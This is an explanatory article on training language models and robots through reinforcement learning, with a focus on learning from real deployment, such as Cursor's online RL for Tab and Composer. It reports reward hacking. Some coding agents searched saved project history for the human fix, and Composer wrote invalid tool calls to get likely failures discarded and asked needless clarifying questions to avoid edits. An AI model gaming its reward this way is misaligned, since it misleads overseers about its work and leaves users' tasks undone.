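# Reinforcement learning from real-world deployment as the next way to train AI

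## How language models are trained, and what deployment adds

Deployment learning means updating an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, based on its interactions with real users and environments after release. Most developers of large language models today instead train a model on text that people wrote and on exercises they create themselves, release it, and leave its weights unchanged until the next version.

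Some researchers expect that AI agents will soon improve mainly by learning from the results of their own actions in real use. Agents would still start with human-written data and training before release. The best-known statement of this idea is a 2025 essay by two reinforcement learning researchers, Silver and Sutton. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* predicts that experience will "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data" used in today's systems. How large a change this would be depends on how developers train models now.

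### From text prediction to an assistant

A large language model is a neural network that reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training changes the network's weights, which determine those probabilities. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes this process at length for a model of the same name, which has about a trillion weights and uses some 35 billion of them on any one token. Microsoft AI built the model from scratch, without training it on the outputs of other companies' models, so readers can trace where the data came from at each stage. The model is not among the strongest of 2026.

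In pretraining, the first stage, the model receives passages from a very large body of text and predicts the next token at each position. The training program compares each prediction with the actual next token. The error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. It is about 4.6 if that probability was 1% and about 0.7 if it was 50%. An algorithm then calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, and moves it slightly that way. Microsoft AI did this over 30 trillion tokens of web pages, public code, books, academic papers and news, and tried to keep AI-generated text out. It then used another 3.55 trillion tokens, with more emphasis on science, mathematics and code.

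The resulting base model does little except continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows an example in which the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 is given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida and an executive order and to produce scraps of web metadata. Tülu 3, a model with further training, answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops. Developers use the term "post-training" for everything they do after pretraining, and it has three main methods.

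Supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token loss on requests paired with good responses. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, used about ten thousand examples, according to Lambert, most of them written by people. Two years later, Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them written by other models. This stage teaches the form of an answer. The model still learns by imitation, because the loss measures how closely it matches the example, not whether the answer would have worked.

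The other two methods are forms of reinforcement learning (RL). The model writes its own responses, something scores them, and the training program changes the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The two methods differ in where the score comes from.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes indirectly from people. Raters compare several responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' preferences. The reward model can then score millions of new responses that no person will ever read. Microsoft AI hired its annotators through several vendors, had them score responses from 1 to 5 side by side, and used as the reward the probability that its reward model gave to a 5. Because a reward model only approximates what people want, a policy that chases its score too hard can drift into responses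 that score well and read badly. The usual remedy is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those it started with, and β sets the price of moving.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as an ongoing process in which developers repeatedly revise the preference data, reward models and safety policies, rather than the single pass shown in textbook diagrams. This process already uses some material from deployment. Microsoft AI takes part of its prompts for training style and honesty from logs of Copilot, its consumer assistant, after removing personal information and excluding users who have opted out. The logs supply realistic questions, but the scores still come from the reward model and AI judges and don't reflect what happened with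 the original user's problem.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. For mathematics and science, Microsoft AI assembled more than five million problems with known answers, and software, or in some cases an AI judge, compares the model's final answer with the correct one. For programming contests, the check is a set of test cases. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) argues for such checks wherever a task allows them, because a trained reward model adds noise that can overwhelm the signal. According to Verma (2026) in *What Broke & Why*, fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and verifiable rewards teach judgment.

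The order of these stages varies. InstructGPT went from fine-tuning to RLHF. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) places RLVR first, then a separate round of RL on software engineering, then RLHF. Microsoft AI began RL directly on its base model, which had not been trained on any examples of step-by-step reasoning, and produced three specialists, one for science and mathematics, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then merged the three into one model through supervised fine-tuning on solutions the specialists had produced, and finished with a short further round of RL.

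RL used to take a small share of the computing used for training. By Lambert's figures, the RL for DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that popularised RLVR in January 2025, took 147,000 GPU-hours, against 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis for Anthropic and OpenAI combined. It has pretraining falling from 67% of their computing in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the last quarter of 2026, while post-training and RL rise from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are projections, but leading laboratories already use more computing to train models on their own attempts than to train them to predict human text, and they do nearly all of this training before release.

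### One bug, many attempts

The terms used in RL are easiest to learn from an example. A coding agent, which is a language model connected to tools in a loop, is given the task of fixing a calendar library that crashes on 29 February.

In Microsoft AI's set-up, the agent works inside a container, an isolated copy of a computer system that holds the code from before a human programmer fixed the bug. It has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The model reads the bug report and writes a command. The surrounding software runs the command and adds the output to the text the model has read so far. The model then reads the longer text and writes the next command.

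The policy is the model seen as a rule for choosing what to do. In each situation, it assigns a probability to every possible action, and training changes only these probabilities. For example, after reading the crash message, the agent might open the date-parsing file with probability 0.6, run the existing tests with probability 0.3, and do something else with probability 0.1.

A rollout is one complete attempt, from the bug report to the final edit. It ends when the agent stops calling tools or reaches a limit on steps, text or time. Rollouts on software tasks are long. In his talk, Lambert charts a day's worth of production training at Microsoft AI, in which the median rollout took 93 minutes and 249 turns.

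The reward is the score at the end of an attempt, which Microsoft AI computes from tests that the agent cannot see while it works. Tests that failed before the human programmer's fix and passed after it must now pass, and tests that passed all along must still pass. The agent's opinion of its own patch does not affect the score. Some agents still scored without repairing anything, for instance by searching the project's saved history for the human fix. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Microsoft AI responded by deleting all later history from the container.

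A single score means little by itself, because the bug may be easy or hard. Microsoft AI therefore has the model attempt the same problem 128 times, each in a fresh container, and compares the attempts with one another. Each rollout receives an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and 32 of the 128 attempts pass. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The training program raises the probability of the tokens in successful rollouts and lowers it in failed ones, in proportion to the size of the advantage. It applies the same advantage to every token of a rollout, so a pointless detour on the way to a correct patch gets as much credit as the decisive edit. The useful steps stand out only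 over many rollouts. If all 128 attempts fail, or all pass, every advantage is zero and the weights do not change. Microsoft AI discards any problem that the model solves less than 10% or more than 80% of the time.

The update changes the policy slightly. A copy of the weights saved after any update is called a checkpoint. Developers resume training from checkpoints, compare them, and eventually release one. For example, the two versions of Mellum 2 come from separate RL runs that started from different fine-tuned checkpoints and never shared weights afterwards.

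Rollouts are on-policy data when the version of the model being trained produced them, so they show its current habits and mistakes. Training on rollouts from an older version may penalize errors the model no longer makes or reward tricks it no longer uses. The training program can correct for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, but the correction becomes erratic as the versions drift apart. Some drift is unavoidable when rollouts last an hour and a half. Microsoft AI sends new weights to the machines that generate rollouts after every five training steps, and discards any rollout from a version more than eight such updates old. By that standard, logs of how people used a model months ago are very out of date.

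### Weights and context

Suppose a company deploys the agent after it has been trained. On Monday, a programmer tells it that the test database needs a restart before every test run. The agent restarts the database each time for the rest of the session. On Tuesday, in a new session, it runs the tests without restarting the database.

Monday's instruction was in the context, the text the model reads before it produces each token. A model can adapt a great deal to its context, which is called in-context learning, but the adaptation lasts only as long as the text remains there. The context also has a maximum length, which is 256,000 tokens for MAI-Thinking-1. The weights, the numbers the model uses to read every text, are stored in a separate file, and reading does not change them.

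A released model's weights normally stay fixed. The software that serves users only runs the model to produce answers. Changing the weights would also require a score, a calculation of how each weight contributed to it, and a training system to apply the result. One practical reason to keep the weights fixed is that thousands of customers typically share one checkpoint, so updating it with what it learned from one company's database would change the model for all of them. Another is testing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers usually alternate between post-training and tests until the model meets their specifications. Those results apply to the weights they tested, so if the weights change after release, the changed model is, strictly speaking, untested.

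Products can pass some information between sessions by saving notes and inserting them into the next context. The agent could then read on Tuesday that the database needs a restart. This helps, but it only gives the model more to read and does not change how well it reads or reasons. Silver and Sutton observe that in current systems "little or no information carries over" from one episode to the next. A footnote to their essay counts both weight updates and adaptation in context as learning, but deployment learning covers only weight updates.

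### What deployment would add

In the calendar library example, the agent's task in the container ended when the hidden tests passed. In a real company, a colleague might then reject the patch because it is hard to read, or accept it and find a week later that it slowed down the payroll system. The agent that wrote the patch may never find out, and even if it does, the information goes into a context that soon disappears. Deployment learning would use such outcomes to change the model's weights, either within the hour or in time for the next version.

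Evidence that agents should learn from experience does not automatically support the claim that they should learn from live use. Experience here means data that agents produce by acting and observing the result. The container already provides it, 128 attempts at a time, and the laboratories' spending suggests they agree that agents should learn this way. In live use, the accounts and machines are real and no reset will undo a mistake. Silver and Sutton's main example of success, the mathematics program AlphaProof, generated a hundred million proofs by working against a formal proof system, with no users involved. Their health assistant, which would follow a person's sleep and exercise for months, could learn only from live use, and they present it as a future possibility.

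The case for deployment learning therefore depends on three questions. Is it needed, or can human data and simulated environments teach an agent what it would otherwise have to learn in deployment? Can it work, given that a real user usually makes a request only once, seldom scores the response, and needs the model to keep its other skills and stay safe as it changes? And will it happen soon, or will developers keep releasing finished checkpoints for years?

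## What counts as learning from deployment

Whether AI agents already learn from deployment depends partly on what counts as learning. Many products now remember a user's preferences and past projects. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts this kind of memory as continual learning if the deployed system turns its experience into a lasting improvement, checks that the change breaks nothing else, and carries it forward. By that definition, learning from deployment is already the core business of more than 20 start-ups.

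Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster whose essays have drawn much attention to the subject, uses a narrower definition. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), he defines continual learning as "the model's weights getting updated from deployment", and finds only a few specialized products that do it. Silver and Sutton are closer to the broad view, since in a footnote they also count adaptation in context. Their whole forecast could come true even if released models keep the same weights.

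### Five degrees

Five arrangements are called learning from deployment, and they differ in what changes, how fast, and for whom. The last column of the table concerns the word "mainly" in the proposal.

| Degree | What changes | How fast | For whom | Could it be the main source of improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Notes and memory | Text that the model reads; the weights stay fixed | By the next session | One user or team | For local knowledge only |
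| 2. Periodic retraining on logs | The shared weights | Weeks or months | All users | Yes, if the logs contribute more than all other training |
| 3. Short-cycle RL | The shared weights | Hours or days | All users of the product | Between major versions, perhaps |
| 4. Separate weights | One customer's copy of the model, or an add-on to it | As often as the customer's data allows | One user or organisation | For that customer |
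| 5. A single unbroken stream | The agent's own weights | At every step | That agent | Yes, over a long enough life |

If the coding agent from the earlier example had notes, it would restart the test database on Tuesday, but its weights would stay the same. The other four arrangements change the weights, so only they count as learning from deployment.

In periodic retraining, the developer trains the next version on many users' sessions, and that version might then check the database sooner when debugging any company's code. Whether this counts as learning from deployment depends on which part of the logs the developer uses. Microsoft AI's use of Copilot logs is a borderline case because it takes the users' questions but not how the conversations turned out. Training on whether users kept the agent's patches would count much more clearly.

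Some people would not call even that continual learning. The blog post *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* argues that if Anthropic trained a new release on successful coding sessions every month, the model's general understanding would improve, but its knowledge of what has happened so far in a particular job would still exist only in its context. This is a good reason to doubt that monthly retraining could automate whole jobs, but the model would still have learned from deployment.

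Short-cycle RL trains each checkpoint on live use of the previous one. Cursor, which makes a code editor, can release a new checkpoint every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor keeps the cycle short so that the data stay close to on-policy. The paper also describes simulated coding environments as the primary way to train such models, so frequent updates do not make live use the main source of the model's ability.

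With separate weights, the database restart could become part of only one company's model. The developer can give the company a full copy of the model or an adapter, a small set of trainable weights attached to a frozen shared model. Engram, a start-up featured in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, wants to put a team's knowledge into the weights so that the model knows a company the way a long-serving employee does. As of June 2026, Patel had seen no product whose weights learned different things for different users. He attributes this to how little data one person's sessions contain.

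Another obstacle is the computing needed to run private copies of a model. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 uses its chips efficiently only when it generates more than 2,400 sequences at once from the same weights. A large company might produce that much traffic, but a single user with a private copy might need over 100 times as much computing per answer. What one copy learns also stays in that copy unless the developer finds a way to merge it into the shared model, which Patel expects to be harder than updating the copy.

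An agent in a single unbroken stream would have no sessions. For years, it would act, observe the result, update its weights and act again. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) describes continual RL, the setting that requires such agents, as one in which the best agents never stop learning. The usual mathematics of RL instead treats the world as a fixed set of states for which a best policy exists, so an agent that has found this policy can stop learning.

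Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, use a different model, in which the chance of each observation depends on the agent's entire history:

next observation ~ e(h, a)

Here h is everything the agent has done and seen so far, a is its next action, and e is the environment. Because h only grows, the agent never faces exactly the same situation twice, and nobody can reset it. This arrangement best fits Silver and Sutton's phrase "streams of experience" and is the furthest from current practice. Cursor, for example, collects billions of tokens for each update because the signal from users is too noisy to learn from in small amounts.

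Whether agents improve "mainly" through deployment depends on how much of their improvement comes from live use. A developer could measure this by training the next version twice, once with the data from live use and once without it. If the version trained without it were nearly as good, agents would not be improving mainly through deployment, even if their weights changed every hour. Patel's description of late 2027 would meet this standard, since he writes that training before release will by then no longer be the main way that AI gets better.

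### Continual learning, RLVR and synthetic data

People often use "continual learning" and "learning from deployment" as synonyms, but the research field called continual learning grew up around a different problem. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, describe the classical version. A model learns tasks 1 to K in order. At task k it can no longer freely use the data from earlier tasks, but it must keep the total loss

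L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₖ

low, where each L is the model's expected error on one task. The difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task ruins performance on old ones. Hou and colleagues point out that classical work assumed that all of this happens in a training stage before deployment. Continual learning can therefore take place entirely in a laboratory. Conversely, a developer who trained every new version from scratch on old data and fresh user logs would be doing deployment learning without having to solve the classical problem.

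RLVR is a way of scoring attempts, and the attempts can happen anywhere. Microsoft AI's coding agent earns verifiable rewards in a container that nobody depends on, so its experience doesn't come from live use. An agent that booked real flights could also be scored automatically, by whether the airline issued the ticket, and its experience would come from live use.

Synthetic data is text that a model writes for use in training, such as a million invented customer conversations. It counts as experience only if something outside the model responded to what it wrote. The two overlap when a developer fine-tunes another model on an agent's successful rollouts, since a model wrote the text but the developer used real test results to choose which of it to keep. Silver and Sutton object to fixed procedures for generating data, which they expect a stronger agent to outgrow. They also note that experience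 can include interactions with people. A user who corrects an agent's work supplies both human data and experience.

### Three hard cases

Some coding agents rewrite their own instruction files after a session. The agent then behaves differently because of what happened with a real user, so Gradient Flow would count this as learning, and Silver and Sutton's footnote seems to allow it. But it is not deployment learning, because the weights stay the same. Because the changes are in a file, a user can delete a bad instruction or give the file to another model. In *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), Mistral Large read notes that Claude Sonnet 5 had built up, and its success rate on banking tasks rose by 22 percentage points. Nobody could transfer an update to Claude's weights into Mistral's model this way.

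A theorem prover that practises only inside a proof checker, as AlphaProof did, learns from experience but not from deployment. Its weights change, and its reward depends on whether the checker accepts its proofs, but no user relies on those proofs and the developer can repeat any attempt. If mathematicians began sending the prover their own conjectures and the developer trained it on its attempts to prove them, it would be learning from deployment, even with the same algorithm.

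Suppose a company trains a recommendation model once on last year's click logs and then freezes it. The clicks came from real people responding to an older system's choices, so the logs contain no evidence about how readers would react to an article that system never showed. The model has learned from live use of the older system rather than from its own. If the company released the model, recorded the clicks on its recommendations and trained a successor on them, that would be periodic retraining. Even then, the extent to which the successor learns from its own use depends on how similar the two models are. A checkpoint five hours old is almost the same model as its successor, while one from last year may behave quite differently.

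### Can notes replace weight updates?

Patel's best-known argument against notes is an analogy from a 2025 post for the Dwarkesh Podcast. A student picks up a saxophone for the first time, makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next beginner reads the notes and tries. The notes get longer and better, but no student plays well on a first attempt, because playing takes practice that changes the player. Patel thinks agents that pass text files from session to session have the same problem.

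Aubakirova and Bornstein add in *Why We Need Continual Learning* (2026) that some knowledge cannot be put into words, such as the visual texture that distinguishes a tumour from a harmless mark on a medical scan. They work for a venture capital firm and wrote partly to promote start-ups in this field, but they accept that learning in context works and may remain the more successful approach.

The LessWrong essay *Or: When Memories Get Good* gives the main reply. An agent could keep short memories permanently in its context, such as the fact that a company prefers to communicate in German, and store detailed documentation on disk to search when needed. In the author's example, a model has a context of a million tokens and a task needs half of it, which leaves 500,000 tokens for memories. At ten tasks a day and 1,000 tokens of new memories per task, that space lasts 50 days, by which time a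 newer model may be available to compress the notes and continue from them. Longer contexts would extend this period. The author concedes that notes do not make a model more intelligent, and relies on the next release for that.

Much of the disagreement is about what a new worker lacks. The students in the saxophone analogy have never played, whereas a language model that reads notes about a payroll system already knows how to program. The analogy is strong when the model lacks the underlying skill. In much office work, though, the model lacks only facts about the workplace, and the analogy is weak.

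Experiments so far support notes more than the analogy would suggest. Tablan and colleagues, who work for a company that sells a memory system, gave agents 97 simulated banking tasks, four times each, and let them write rules after every attempt. When Mistral Large was told only whether it had succeeded, its success rate rose to 1.6 times that of the same model without memory. When it was also given the correct actions after a failure, its success rate rose to 2.6 times that baseline. Because the agents repeated the same tasks, the result shows that notes can preserve a solution, but it is much weaker evidence that the agents got better at unfamiliar work.

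*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour et al., 2026) avoided this problem by scoring each task before the agent could learn from it. The study gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, 109 tasks in four settings, including one code repository and one database. The model solved 28.8% of them with no learning, 37.0% with RL updates to its weights, 49.4% with records of its earlier attempts in context, and 51.6% with both. The sequences were only 21 to 44 tasks long, so the weights had little time to improve. On the longest sequence, the database tasks, weight updates did about as well as context.

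Having past solutions in its context also made the agent increasingly likely to submit database queries without first running them. Adding RL restored much of this checking, which suggests that weight updates can improve how an agent uses its notes.

Notes do less well when the work changes. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) reports tests of eight methods on another small model. One method, which kept rewriting the model's instructions, raised accuracy on financial questions by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of the gain when the training moved on to biology. A real product could avoid part of that loss by keeping its finance and biology notes in separate files. Another method, which updated the model's weights, retained all three subjects in that test. But when the researchers used it to update the model's knowledge from Wikipedia, it damaged the model's knowledge of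 facts that had not changed.

Written lessons can also mislead an agent in a new setting. Lin, Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Do Prompt-Side Agent Playbooks Transfer?*, moved written procedures between models and between airline, retail and telecom service tasks. Only one of the 135 effects they measured remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In one task, chosen as an illustration, a telecom complaint procedure led an airline agent to issue an unnecessary certificate, and the agent's success rate fell from 62% to 12%.

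None of these experiments tested tacit skills like playing the saxophone, and most used small models. But they do set a standard for claims that an agent must change its weights to learn a job. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) argues that researchers should compare any system that learns by changing its weights with a matched one that keeps explicit notes. If they compared it only with an agent that remembers nothing, they would credit the weights with gains that a text file might have provided.

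## Systems that already update their weights from real use

Cursor has trained two of its models, Tab and Composer, on how customers responded to them, releasing new weights several times a day. Tab completes code while a programmer types, and Composer is an agent that carries out whole requests. The mechanism is easier to see in Tab because its task and reward are simpler.

### Code completion and the value of silence

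Cursor Tab runs every time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. It predicts the next edit, and if it is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor uses the programmer's decision to accept or reject each suggestion as the training signal.

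Too many wrong suggestions break a programmer's concentration. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, dealt with this in 2022 by adding a small separate model, according to an outside analysis by Parth Thakkar. That model looked at 11 features of the situation, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor wanted Tab itself to stop producing bad suggestions, so it changed Tab's weights with a policy-gradient method. The basic formula is

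∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s, θ) ]

In this formula, θ is the model's weights, and J(θ) is the average reward the model receives with them. The situation s is the user's code at that moment, and the action a is either a particular suggestion or no suggestion. R(s, a) is the reward that followed. The policy π(a | s, θ) is the probability that the model takes action a in situation s. The gradient ∇ is the direction to move the weights that increases a quantity fastest, so ∇ log π points towards weights that make the action more likely. E is the average over everything the model did.

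Multiplying that direction by the reward makes rewarded actions more likely and penalised ones less likely, as in the calendar example. In that example the model could compare 128 attempts at the same bug, but Tab gets only one attempt at each situation, because a programmer types a given line only once. The signal therefore emerges only from the average over a very large number of attempts.

Jackson and his co-authors use a simple reward as an example. Suppose Tab should show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. Cursor could then give 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

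0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is +0.35 at p = 0.6, so showing the suggestion is better than silence, but at p = 0.1 it is −0.15, so silence is better. Silence always has a reward of zero, so it never changes the weights directly. Each rejection makes a suggestion less likely, and silence becomes more likely as a result because the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1. Cursor could set any other threshold t with a reward of 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. Its actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for the suggestion's size and possible jumps to other places in the code.

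Because the formula works only with on-policy data, Cursor has to release the new version after each update and watch what users do with it. A full cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, each cycle covers roughly 25 to 33 million requests.

Cursor released the resulting model in September 2025. It made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous model, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the total number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If users had previously accepted 30 out of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject about 49 instead of 70. Most of the improvement therefore came from suggestions that Tab no longer made. Cursor does not say whether the two models differed in anything besides this training.

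### A coding agent with a new checkpoint every five hours

Composer is harder to score than Tab. A user may keep its edit, undo it, or write back to complain, and the response can take up to an hour. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor turns these responses into new weights, a method they call real-time RL. Each five-hour cycle has five steps:

1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current checkpoint, until it has billions of tokens of interactions.
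2. Cursor converts the responses into rewards. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the company looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about a particular response.
3. The training program calculates how to adjust all the model's weights, and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its test suites to check that nothing has become significantly worse. One of them is CursorBench, which *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as a set of tasks from the company's own engineers' coding sessions. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code.
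5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint to users and starts collecting data from it.

Moving the weights around the world is difficult because a full copy of the model takes up about a terabyte. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which runs part of Cursor's computing, says one RL step changes only some of the weights. The two companies therefore send a compressed record of the changes, which may be 20 times smaller than the model. The machines that serve the model then pause for about 30 seconds to load the changes. The companies built this system for training in simulated environments, and Cassano says real-time RL uses it too.

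Cursor ran an A/B test of the method on Composer 1.5, giving different users different versions and comparing the results. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor does not give the number of users, the length of the test or the margin of error, so the two smaller changes are hard to interpret. Those two measures also appear to capture much the same behaviour as the reward. The test suggests that training improved what Cursor was aiming at, but it doesn't show whether the code improved in ways users didn't notice.

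### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Composer also learned to raise its score without helping anyone. The agent reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer began to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as negative examples.

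The other trick was harder to recognise as a fault, because Cursor does want Composer to ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. The reward did not penalise asking too many, and the share of responses that contained edits began to fall steeply. Engineers noticed the decline in their monitoring data and changed the reward to stabilise the rate of edits.

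Both tricks relied on the effect that taught Tab to stay silent. If an attempt has a negative expected reward, training makes any option that scores zero more likely. Cursor wanted this for Tab, since a programmer loses little when no suggestion appears, but a programmer who has asked Composer to change some code still needs the change.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live use than in simulation but also more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get work done and will object. The clarifying questions only partly support this argument. Cursor noticed them because it was tracking how often Composer made edits, and by then users had presumably been answering unnecessary questions for some time. A similar fault in behavior Cursor did not measure could have lasted much longer.

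### Why Cursor still trains mostly in simulation

Cassano says Cursor still needs simulated environments despite its many users, for two reasons. First, real-time RL is inefficient because expensive chips sit idle while each large batch of fresh data comes in. Second, it can only improve a model that is already good, because people won't use a bad one enough to provide feedback.

Dzhulgakov adds that a model can learn from only one attempt at each user request, and that a customer has to deal with the result if that attempt fails.

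Cursor followed this logic in developing Composer 2. It started with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion weights, and trained it further on a large amount of text, mostly code. It then used RL in environments that imitated real Cursor sessions, where the model made several attempts at each task. Dzhulgakov compares live training to the cherry on top of this process, and Cassano hopes it will one day play a much bigger part.

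Longer tasks may slow the cycle. As agents work for hours in the background, users will respond less often, although each response will be clearer because it concerns a finished piece of work. Cassano has been trying to shorten the cycle, but expects to have to lengthen it again as responses become less frequent.

### Advertisements trained on clicks

Meta offers Facebook advertisers a tool that rewrites their text so they can run several versions of an ad. Early versions of the tool's language model only imitated curated rewrites. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes their successor, AdLlama, which Meta trained to write text that people click on.

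The training data came from advertisers, many of whom had already tested several human-written texts for one ad while keeping the image, title and target audience the same. For each pair of texts, Meta marked the one with the higher click rate as preferred, then trained a reward model on these pairs. This is how RLHF works, except that the preferences come from the clicks of thousands of Facebook users instead of a hired rater. A reward model trained to predict click rates directly was worse at identifying which of two similar texts would do better.

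Meta then used RL to train a seven-billion-parameter model, scoring its ads with the reward model. It added a length penalty to the usual RLHF objective because the model otherwise tended to write overly long ads.

From February to April 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to either AdLlama or an imitation model built on the same base. Over ten weeks, the advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. Those with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate, about 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The standard error that Jiang and colleagues report implies a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 13%, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, although they ran no more ads overall, which suggests that they liked its proposals better.

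Advertisers usually want sales, which clicks measure imperfectly. Meta used clicks because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. The tool also depends on a person's judgment, since an advertiser has to choose a text before anyone else sees it.

AdLlama learned in a single round from the public's response to human-written ads, so, like the recommendation model trained on old click logs, it is not yet a case of deployment learning. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of the model's own ads back into training as a next step. They expect this would help it follow new trends and perhaps discover some by trying styles that no advertiser has used. Their test does show that a reward built from the public's behaviour can improve a language model's results in a real market.

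### Robots that learn from their own attempts

Language models can practise in containers, but a robot that folds laundry has to handle real cloth. Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025) explains why demonstrations alone are not enough. A robot trained to imitate people will make small mistakes, such as gripping an object slightly off-centre. Each mistake leads to a situation less like the demonstrations, which makes a bigger mistake more likely. To learn to recover, the robot needs data from the situations its own behaviour creates.

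*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company collects and uses such data. The model controls two robotic arms based on camera images and a written instruction. It first learns from tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations on many kinds of robot, and then from demonstrations of one task. Next, it attempts that task on its own while people record whether each attempt succeeds. In some attempts, an operator takes over when the robot makes a mistake and shows it how to recover.

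The reward is −1 for every time step until the task is finished, 0 at the end of a success, and a large penalty at the end of a failure. A second network, called the value function, learns to predict the total reward still to come. For an attempt that is going well, this is simply minus the number of steps left. The company can then score a short stretch of movement:

advantage = reward during the stretch + predicted value after it − predicted value before it

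Suppose the value function predicts that making an espresso will take 400 more steps. If the robot works for 50 steps and the prediction falls to 320, the advantage is −50 − 320 + 400 = +30, because the robot has progressed faster than expected. If the robot instead grips the coffee handle badly and the prediction falls only to 390 over those 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 390 + 400 = −40. The grip gets a negative advantage even if the robot doesn't fail until it tries to fit the handle into the machine. The calendar agent's training, by contrast, gave every token in an attempt the same credit.

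The company uses these scores to add the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the model's input, rather than feeding them into a policy gradient. It then trains the model to reproduce all the recorded movements, good and bad. When the robot is deployed, its input always contains the positive label. This method lets the company reuse old attempts, which helps because robots produce data so slowly. Robots trained on the same data with two established RL methods successfully folded far fewer shirts per hour.

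Amin and colleagues found large gains from little data. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they collected 300 attempts on four robots in each of two rounds, without human corrections. Successful folds per hour rose by 50%. Assembling cardboard boxes used more data, with 600 unaided attempts and 360 attempts with human corrections per round. Successful assemblies per hour fell after the first round but were double the starting rate by the end of the second. On the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

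Another experiment targeted one fault. The robot often folded a particular T-shirt with the collar facing down, so the company counted only folds with the collar facing up as successes. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. The company also ran its trained robots for long stretches outside these tests. One made espresso for 13 hours, and another assembled 59 boxes for chocolates in a factory.

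These robots learned from the real world, but most of the work around them was like that of a laboratory. People judged each attempt, stepped in to correct mistakes, and put the objects back before the next try. Physical Intelligence also updated the model in rounds rather than continuously. In each round, it gathered a batch of attempts and retrained the original pretrained checkpoint on all the data collected so far for the task. Restarting from that checkpoint kept the model from drifting over several rounds. The company expects that once robots are in wide use, their experience could become their largest source of data.

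### Grok 4.5 and the logs of a coding product

A case from July 2026 used far more user data, but less directly. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes a model that Cursor and SpaceXAI trained jointly on data that included trillions of Cursor tokens. These tokens recorded how developers worked with coding agents and how the agents interacted with code and tools. This is periodic retraining on logs. Grok 4.5 is also meant for finance, legal work and other tasks, so the effects of this retraining reach well beyond one product.

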